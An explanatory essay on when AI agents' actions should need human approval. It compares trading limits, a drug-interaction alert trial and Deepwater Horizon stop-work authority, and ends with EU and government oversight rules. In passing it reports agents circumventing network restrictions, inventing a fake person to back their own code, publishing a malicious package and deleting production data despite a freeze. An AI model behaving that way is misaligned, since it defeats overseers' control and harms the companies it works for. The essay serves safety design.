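In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It covers brokers that trade directly on US stock exchanges and similar systems, or that give customers access to them. The broker's controls must reject an order before it enters the market if it would exceed a preset limit on the customer's credit or the broker's capital. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat an earlier order.

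The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that these controls must be automated if any electronic system helps carry out the trade, even if a person typed the order. A broker on an exchange floor who takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand may use manual checks instead. The staff's main concern is that errors in automated trading can multiply and spread to other firms before anyone reacts.

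The broker must also keep control of the limits, so a customer can't raise its own credit limit during the day. The rule doesn't specify amounts, so each broker chooses its own thresholds and must be able to justify them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers, lists common failures. Some firms set limits that are unreasonable for their business or exempt certain types of order. Others raise a limit temporarily without making sure it goes back down.

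The US rule did not govern the London desk's sales on European exchanges. British rules also required suitable limits, and Citigroup broke those rules. A legal duty to have limits therefore doesn't ensure a firm has suitable ones. New York's basket limit came more than two years after the SEC adopted its rule, but neither British notice says the rule was the reason for the limit.

FINRA accepts soft warnings as part of the system. The practices it considers effective include having staff record why they released an order that triggered a warning, and having a supervisor separately review those reasons. A review the next day is too late to stop the order, but it can show that traders are dismissing a warning by reflex, or that the warning is usually wrong and needs a better threshold.

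### Why doctors override alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about risky doses and drug combinations, but doctors frequently override these alerts. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, University of Pennsylvania researcher Brian Strom believes most alerts have had little effect, largely because clinicians ignore them.

Many overrides are correct. In International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, Strom says that there are millions of drug interactions but that researchers have shown very few to matter to patients. A doctor is right to override an alert about a harmless interaction. She may also knowingly accept a real risk because the patient needs both drugs, and manage it by, for example, lowering a dose and ordering more blood tests. A high override rate is therefore no better evidence of carelessness than the high approval rate for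 permission prompts.

Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, point out that large numbers of alerts may lead doctors to override important ones as well as unimportant ones. They studied doctors at a Japanese university hospital who needed a password to override an alert. A password makes it harder to dismiss an alert by accident, but it doesn't bring in a second opinion, because the prescribing doctor enters it.

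Alerts still seem to do some good. Even if doctors override four out of five, the remaining one can improve a prescription. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing. Most of those that measured patients' health also reported a benefit. Successful alerts may be more likely to reach publication, but the review is still evidence that soft warnings can help.

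An alert can also change behaviour for the worse if its advice is wrong. The same review describes a hospital alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics around heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after it was introduced, though the rise may have had another cause.

### A near-hard stop on two drugs

Strom and his colleagues expected a more forceful alert to work better than the usual ones. They chose the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together raise the risk of bleeding. According to Penn Medicine, the university's hospital system, Strom considered this one of the very few interactions known to matter.

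The trial began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, to two groups. One group faced a near-hard limit, with software that refused any order that would combine the drugs. Clinicians could get past the refusal by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, or by telephoning the pharmacist. The other group had the hospitals' usual safeguard, a pharmacist's call to the clinician about the risk. The trial didn't compare either safeguard with an ordinary pop-up.

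| | Near-hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Clinician reordered the drug within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

The researchers counted it as a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, the near-hard stop was about four times as effective as the control. Clinicians held back after 111 of the 194 alerts, about 85 more than the 26 or so expected at the control group's rate. The measure may overstate the stop's benefit, because it excludes any prescription changed after a pharmacist called at, say, 15 minutes.

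Four patients in the near-hard stop group received an urgently needed drug up to three days late. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Strom thought something had probably distracted the clinicians before they called the pharmacist. The trial's main measure would have counted these delays as successes, because a clinician who forgets about an order doesn't reorder the drug within ten minutes.

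Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients came to harm. The university's ethics board still ended the trial in February 2007, almost a month early. The board had been reluctant to approve the trial because its members thought the new alert would so obviously work that it would be unethical to give the control group only the usual telephone call. They allowed it on condition that the researchers monitor it for harm.

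It is hard to say whether the near-hard stop did more good than harm overall. There was one serious delay for about every 21 additional orders that clinicians held back, so the stop was worthwhile if the average order held back would have done more than about a twentieth as much harm as a delay. The published comparison covers orders, not bleeding, so it can't settle this. David Bates, a Boston physician who wrote an editorial on the trial, thought the delay was riskier than the combination for the patients who needed the antibiotic, which is the best drug for some serious infections.

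The software blocked the last risky order as reliably as the first, but it also blocked the combination for patients who urgently needed both drugs. The researchers had foreseen one common exception, the pneumonia, and had given clinicians a quick way to declare it. For any other exception, a busy clinician had to make a telephone call.

Wrongly blocking an action usually does less harm in trading than in medicine. A trader whose valid order is rejected knows at once and can ask for a higher limit, although the bank carries the client's risk in the meantime. On a hospital ward, nobody may notice for days that a patient is missing a drug because the order was blocked. AWS recommends blocking any operation that nobody approves in time, but this is safe only if the operation can wait.

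### Exceptions and who approves them

Strom recommended using hard stops very sparingly. His example was a block on prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Such a rule has few legitimate exceptions, so it should cause few false blocks. But it also prevents fewer mistakes than a broad rule, so a hospital would still need warnings or pharmacists to catch the rest. The Philadelphia hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call about warfarin and the antibiotic. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

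Another remedy is to let a second person override the limit. Someone in a hurry then can't dismiss it alone, but someone must be responsible for contacting the second person. In the trial's near-hard stop group, that was the clinician, and if she forgot, the patient went without the drug. In the control group, it was the pharmacist. The trial didn't test having the software hold the order and alert the pharmacist directly. The pharmacist would then have to release or replace the order, so it would not be lost if the doctor was interrupted.

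That arrangement would need a pharmacist on duty at all hours and a manageable number of requests. The 194 alerts in the trial came to about one a day, few enough for a pharmacist to consider each one properly. If a hospital applied the same procedure to thousands of drug pairs, pharmacists would probably start approving orders without thinking about them.

FINRA's guidance suggests a way to keep exceptions from becoming permanent. A trader who needs a higher credit limit requests it, someone else approves it, and the limit later returns to its original value. A company could handle an agent's permissions the same way. If the agent needs to delete records, an administrator could let it delete from one table for an hour. The software would have to enforce both the approval and the expiry, since Citigroup's traders made hundreds of changes without knowing they needed permission.

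### Where agents differ from traders and doctors

An order's size can be measured, and $196 billion is far too large for any basket that desk would sell. Some agent actions can also be measured, by rows deleted, dollars spent or emails sent. But the PocketOS agent deleted one volume with one request, so a limit on quantity would not have helped. Such a limit also can't distinguish a malicious pull request from a useful one.

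The drug rule is a closer model for such actions because it prohibits a category rather than an amount. Software can check whether a request would delete a production volume about as easily as it can check for two drugs on one patient's chart, but only if the labels are correct. If someone has labelled the production database as a test copy, the rule won't stop the agent from deleting it. Some actions, such as sending a customer a misleading answer, don't fit any category that software can recognise reliably.

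An agent may also try another route to the same result. The Citigroup trader used the route that had no volume limit, which the regulators treat as an accident, but agents have actively searched for such gaps. OpenAI's model spent an hour looking for a way around its network restrictions, and in the tests by Ji and colleagues, agents often edited a file when the usual command was unavailable.

The simplest way around a numerical limit is to split the action. An agent allowed to delete 100 rows per command can delete 40,000 rows with 400 commands. The market access rule addresses this problem by requiring limits on total exposure as well as checks on single orders. A daily cap on deleted rows would work the same way for an agent, although the agent could still spread a large deletion over many days.

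Trading limits can also be enforced at the broker, because every order has to go through one to reach the exchange. But an AI agent that can't email a confidential file may still be able to upload it to a website or include it in a public pull request, so a limit on email alone may give little protection. Cutting off the agent's network access would block all these routes, but it would also stop the agent from doing legitimate work online.

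Exceptions that depend on a stated reason are also riskier with agents. A clinician in the trial could get past the stop by saying that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent pneumonia. A doctor who made that up would risk harming her patient and her own career. An agent has no career to lose, and Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The software should therefore check the reason against a record that the agent can't edit, such as a deletion request signed by the customer.

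In the trial, the delays probably occurred because clinicians didn't pursue an order after the software refused it. Agents can instead persist too much. The agent that published the malicious package took around 1,300 further actions after settling on its plan. But persistence is sometimes useful. An agent that can't delete old customer records might move them to an archive, where anyone who needs them can still find them. Giving the agent a reason for the refusal and an acceptable alternative should make this kind of solution more likely, but the reason could also help it find a way around the limit.

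## Which actions should wait for a person

Software can block an order above a set size or a request to delete a production volume, but it can't determine whether a company wants to drop a particular customer, so a person still has to decide on some actions. How well placed people were to make such decisions varied widely across the main incidents and experiments.

| Case | When a person could act | What that person knew | Authority to stop it | Technical barrier | Outcome |
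|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| myNetwork pull request | Before the merge | The full code and the result of a test | The maintainer could refuse, Demir could only warn | Only authorised accounts could merge | The malware stayed out |
| Malicious PyPI package | After publication | What the package did when it ran | PyPI could withdraw it | No check of the contents before publication | It ran on 15 systems |
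| Lemkin's code freeze | After the deletion | Nothing until he returned | Full | None, because the freeze was only an instruction | He lost data and later got it back |
| Yue's inbox | During the deletion | The agent's messages as it worked | Full, but no working stop command on her phone | None that held | The agent stopped when she killed its processes |
| PocketOS database | After the deletion | Nothing until the data was gone | Full, but too late | A delay that covered the dashboard but not the API | Railway recovered the data after a weekend of disruption |
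| Uber test car | During the drive | A clear view of the road, but she was looking down | Full | Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency brake | A pedestrian died |
| Citigroup basket | Before and during the sale | Correct totals, but also one wrong figure | Full | Limits on single orders but not on the basket | The bank lost $48 million |
| Drug trial | Before the prescription | The patient and the interaction | Full | A near-hard stop | Clinicians held back more risky orders, but four patients waited for urgent drugs |
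| Anthropic's experiment | Before the command | The text of the command | Full | None for the human reviewers | Testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands |

Asking people in time for them to refuse was not enough, because the Citigroup trader and most of Anthropic's testers went ahead.

### When an approval step works

The table can't show how often each arrangement fails, but it does suggest what an approval step needs:

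- The action can't go ahead without approval. GitHub enforced this for the merge, whereas Yue's agent simply lost her instruction to wait.
- Requests are few enough for the reviewer to consider each one.
- The reviewer sees what the action will really do, based on records that the agent can't edit.
- The reviewer has the time and knowledge to judge it. Anthropic's staff lacked the knowledge in the PyPI case.
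- The reviewer can refuse without being punished for it.

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Hossain and colleagues' experiment directly supports giving reviewers better information. The case for sending fewer requests is weaker, because Yan's participants didn't become stricter when they saw fewer prompts. None of the experiments varied the penalty for refusing. The best evidence on the effect of penalties comes from offshore drilling, where companies have long given workers the authority to stop a job.

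### Stop authority on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton was responsible for the cement meant to seal the well. All three companies had policies for stopping unsafe work. Transocean's required each employee to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident.

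The official investigation report, available from the US offshore safety regulator BSEE, found that every witness who testified knew about this authority. Nobody used it that day, although the crew had seen many anomalies. Occupational Health & Safety's *Unmanaged Risk in the Gulf* (2011) notes that the investigators listed the failure to stop work as a contributing cause.

This is a serious objection to relying on stop authority. Even if a company gives it to everyone, nobody may use it when work is behind schedule and a halt is expensive. The people at this well had reasons to keep going. Cost-related measures determined 60% of the rig employees' bonuses, and safety performance only 20%. Of 13 BP performance evaluations investigators examined, 12 counted cost savings. When a contractor suggested an extra cleaning run on the day of the blowout, a BP manager replied that they would never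 know if his "million dollar flush run" was necessary.

But the investigators also found no evidence that anyone on board had identified a risk that would justify shutting down. Nelson reports in *Final Deepwater Horizon JIT report out* that the crew tested whether the cement would hold back the oil and gas, got an abnormal pressure reading, and explained it away as a "bladder effect". By 7:45 p.m. they had probably concluded that the cement was sound. They did not detect the flow from the well until 9:42 p.m.

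An audit the month before had praised the trust among the rig's crew but warned that workers might wrongly believe they knew all the hazards. If the crew thought the well was safe, they had no reason to use their authority to stop work, however free they felt to use it. The disaster is therefore weaker evidence about fear than it first appears, and better evidence that this authority doesn't help people who misread the danger.

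Fear is easier to document in other cases. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) cites a 2012 explosion on another Gulf platform, where contractors did not stop work because they feared losing their jobs. Workers at a California refinery also told the board that production pressure discouraged them from stopping work.

The board criticised the rule that US regulators introduced after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The rule gave workers both the authority and the responsibility to stop dangerous work, so they could be blamed whether or not they stopped it. British rules impose no such duty on safety representatives, and Norwegian law protects them from liability for the cost of a halt. In both countries a public authority can decide when work resumes. Under the US rule, a person chosen by management made that decision.

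People who approve agents' actions can face the same dilemma. Reviewers will approve too much if their company complains about every mistaken refusal, and refuse too much if it punishes every harmful approval. The company could promise not to hold honest refusals against them, and let someone outside the project settle disputes. Managers would have to keep that promise even when a refusal delays a product launch.

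The Chemical Safety Board also argues that losing a critical safeguard should be enough to stop work, even without imminent danger. Software can apply this rule to agents without relying on someone having the courage to stop the work. For example, if last night's backup failed, the system can suspend deletions until someone fixes the backup.

The Deepwater Horizon case is stronger evidence against relying on someone to stop the work than against requiring approval. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that apparently nobody in authority onshore had to examine the test results before work could continue, so it went on unless someone objected. An approval step would have made the work wait until an engineer onshore had looked at the reading and agreed. That engineer might also have accepted the bladder explanation, especially with BP's cost targets in mind.

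### How much harm review prevents

A company can estimate what an approval step is worth with a simple sum:

harm prevented = sum over held actions of (probability of harm × loss × catch rate)

The catch rate can fall as the company holds more actions, so reviewing more of them can prevent less harm.

Suppose an agent takes 100 write actions a day. Five could each cost the company $1,000,000, and the other 95 could each cost it $100. One in 1,000 actions of either kind is harmful. A reviewer who gets few prompts catches 17% of harmful actions, and one who gets all 100 catches an average of 11%. The losses and the rate of harmful actions are invented. The catch rates are loosely based on Anthropic's experiment, and the 11% is an assumed average, halfway between the testers' early and late refusal rates.

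| Arrangement | Catch rate | Harm prevented per day |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews the 5 high-risk actions | 17% | $850 |
| A person reviews all 100 actions | 11% | $551 |
| A person reviews all 100 and attention never falls | 17% | $852 |
| A barrier stops every harmful action among the 5 | 100% | $5,000 |

Without any safeguard, the five high-risk actions cost an average of $5,000 a day and the other 95 cost $9.50 altogether. Reviewing the 95 can't prevent much harm, so it may only distract the reviewer from the five high-risk actions.

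Letting the small actions run without approval would make sense even if reviewers' attention never fell. The 95 extra prompts would then prevent only another $1.62 of harm a day. At five seconds each, they would take about eight minutes of a reviewer's time, which is worth more than $1.62 at most wages.

Choosing the right five actions matters. If the sorting rule misses two of them and sends two ordinary actions instead, the reviewer prevents only about $510 in losses a day, less than by reviewing everything. Reviewing everything would also be better if the 95 ordinary actions each risked more than about $29,000. A company that can't tell which actions are dangerous has less reason to rely on selective review and more reason to restrict the agent.

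The averages also don't show how bad the rare losses are. The company would lose $1,000,000 about once every 200 days without review, and about once every 241 days with a reviewer who catches 17%. A small company might not survive losses at either rate.

The barrier's $5,000 does not include the cost of blocking legitimate actions. The crudest barrier would block all five actions, nearly all of them legitimate. Ignoring the reviewer's time and mistaken refusals, it would still be better than the reviewer who catches 17% of harmful actions if each legitimate action it blocked cost less than about $830. If careful review could catch 70%, that threshold would fall to about $300. A person is therefore most useful when the legitimate version of an action is valuable and no rule can separate it from the harmful one.

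### Removing access before adding reviewers

These figures suggest that a company should remove access the agent doesn't need before adding other safeguards. An agent that only has to find duplicate customers can use a login that can only read the customer table and write suggestions to a separate file. It then can't delete a customer even if it misunderstands the task, and nobody has to approve anything until a person or another program acts on the suggestions.

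If the agent needs to change live data, the next step is to enforce limits on those changes. The database could reject any deletion from the contracts table and cap the number of customers removed each day. The company should test these limits with both ordinary and harmful requests, because the drug trial's near-hard stop also delayed treatment for people who needed it.

Actions the agent can still take should be reversible or delayed where practical. Instead of deleting a customer's record, the agent could mark it as inactive and let the system erase it after 30 days. If such measures cut the loss from each of the five high-risk actions from $1,000,000 to $50,000, the expected loss would fall from $5,000 a day to $250. A reviewer with a 17% catch rate would then prevent $42.50 of that loss a day. If each review took ten minutes and the reviewer's time cost $60 an hour, the five reviews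 would cost $50, so checking afterwards would make more sense.

People should then decide the rare cases that are still dangerous and not captured well by any rule. An email telling thousands of customers that their accounts are closing should wait for a person, because the agent may be unable to check whether this is true. Permanently deleting the record of a customer whose status is disputed should also wait. Correcting a typing error in an internal document doesn't need approval.

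The choice also depends on how much harm a delay could cause. If an agent requests approval to shut down a server that is leaking customer data, blocking the request until Monday could do more harm than a mistaken shutdown. The company needs someone on call, or a rule that allows a limited emergency action such as cutting the server's network connection. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or to management, which helps if one of them is available.

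AWS starts with stricter rules than this order suggests. It lets agents read without approval but asks for one reviewer even for low-risk write actions. For a coding agent that edits files all day, those reviews could easily become the 95 prompts that distract reviewers from the other five. AWS does tell companies to watch for reviewer fatigue and adjust the thresholds. Huang and Zhou instead sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do, which is closer to the calculation above.

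Letting agents read everything freely is also risky. The PocketOS agent, for example, found its token by reading a file. Companies should restrict access to passwords and private data even though reading them changes nothing by itself.

### A second approver

For the few actions that remain, a company might require two people to agree. If two reviewers each caught 17% of harmful actions and made unrelated mistakes, together they would catch about 31% and prevent $1,556 in losses a day in the example. If the second reviewer caught only 5% of what the first let through, they would prevent about $1,060 a day. Doubling the review work would then prevent about $210 more a day than using one reviewer.

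The benefit of a second reviewer depends on the two deciding separately. Each should answer before seeing the other's decision, and ideally they should check the evidence in different ways. For a large deletion of customer records, an engineer could confirm which database the command affects while an account manager checks whether the customers have left.

Joint guidance from government security agencies suggests "consensus controls", in which several agents must agree before an action goes ahead, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*. For riskier systems, the guidance advises combining these controls with human approval. Agents running the same model may miss the same problems, so their agreement could give the human reviewer false confidence. A company would need to test the agents on known harmful actions before counting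 them as separate reviewers.

Two-person approval also requires checking that two real people are involved. The agent in the myNetwork case invented a person to support its own code. Each approval should come from an account that the company has tied to a real employee and that the agent can't use.

### The EU's oversight rule

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) sets rules for human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, it already bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

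This requirement resembles an approval step, because nothing should happen until both people agree. An explanatory passage in the Act, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two, which could make the second opinion less independent. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This exemption can remove the second check for some of the people who may need it most, because a false match in those areas could do great harm.

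Article 14 is looser for high-risk systems in general. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that fit the risk and the system's autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and ignore, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

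The requirement for a safe state is useful because halting an agent halfway through moving customer records between databases might leave some records in both places and others in neither. A safe stop would finish or undo the current batch first. But a stop button would not have saved PocketOS's database. Article 14 does not require every dangerous action to wait for approval, so a provider has to decide, based on the risk, whether a stop button is enough.

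The Act also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness seems a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. Showing the overseer evidence from outside the system would probably help more, and the Act's requirement for effective oversight would allow it.

These duties don't apply yet, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, an agent that tidies a customer database or writes ordinary code probably won't count as high-risk. Most companies that use such agents will need to find rules about approval in another source.

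### Government advice on agents

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026). It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive process is worth keeping before handing it to an agent.

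The agencies call for human approval of high-impact actions, as InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026) reports. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes their conclusion that "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" should come before efficiency until security practices mature. This largely agrees with the order above, in which most of the protection comes from restricting the agent and making its mistakes repairable.

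In its own summary of the joint advice, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to decide before deployment who approves an agent's access, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC also says an agent isn't ready for use if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions. If Yue had tried to stop her agent on a test inbox, she could have discovered there that her phone had no working stop command.

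The NCSC gave further advice in August. DIGIT reports that the agency distinguishes between approving an agent's actions beforehand, monitoring the agent with the ability to intervene, and letting it run without human review. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends both human oversight and technically enforced controls. It accepts that users may need to repeat critical instructions to an agent, but warns them not to rely on prompting alone. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) adds that organisations should remain able to shut agents down immediately.

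ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says in *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* that AISI's report on the myNetwork attack treats human vigilance as more crucial than technical barriers when agents are more capable. ICAEW recommends updating staff training. This seems to reverse AISI's point that the defence had depended on vigilance and might not hold against a stronger agent. Training could still help staff recognise a false identity or a suspicious pull request, but a company that invested in it instead of network restrictions would be improving the less reliable safeguard.

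The official advice contains little information about how well human approval works. A company can name a responsible person, install a stop button and require approval for every important action without knowing whether its reviewers catch 10% or 90% of the harmful ones.

### Should laws require human oversight at all?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also found that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an official is supposedly checking them, and help vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause.

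Anthropic's experiment fits the first part of this criticism well. A tester who clicked "allow" on a dangerous command would still have satisfied a rule that a person must approve each command. Green's second flaw matters if a company drops a better safeguard because it has a reviewer. In the invented example, a company that relied on the 17% reviewer instead of a barrier that stopped half of the harmful actions would lose another $1,650 a day, not counting the cost of false blocks, even though its records would show that a person had approved every action.

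Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. A public vote would be excessive for a private company's coding agent, but the requirement for evidence would be easy to apply. Before relying on its reviewers, the company could test them with planted harmful requests.

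The EU AI Act doesn't rely on human oversight alone, which answers the charge that it treats a person as a substitute for a safe system. Under Article 14, oversight should address risks "in particular where such risks persist" after the Act's other requirements have been applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper on Article 14, lists those requirements, which include risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, specialists likewise say that oversight isn't meant to be a catch-all. Companies may still treat human oversight as a substitute for a safe system, whatever the law intends.

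Agents may also be easier to oversee than the government algorithms that Green studied. A person reviewing a deletion can often check which records it will remove and whether a backup exists, while an official reviewing a prediction that someone will commit a crime can't check whether it will come true. Seeing such facts helped Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, although they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

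Green's criticism is therefore strongest against rules that require only a person's presence. A better rule for high-impact agent actions would require the company to show that the action can't proceed without approval, that reviewers have time to examine it, and that they catch a stated share of planted harmful requests. If reviewers miss too many, the company should have to restrict the agent further. Regulators would need to check how the company chose the test requests, because it could reach almost any catch rate by planting only obvious ones.
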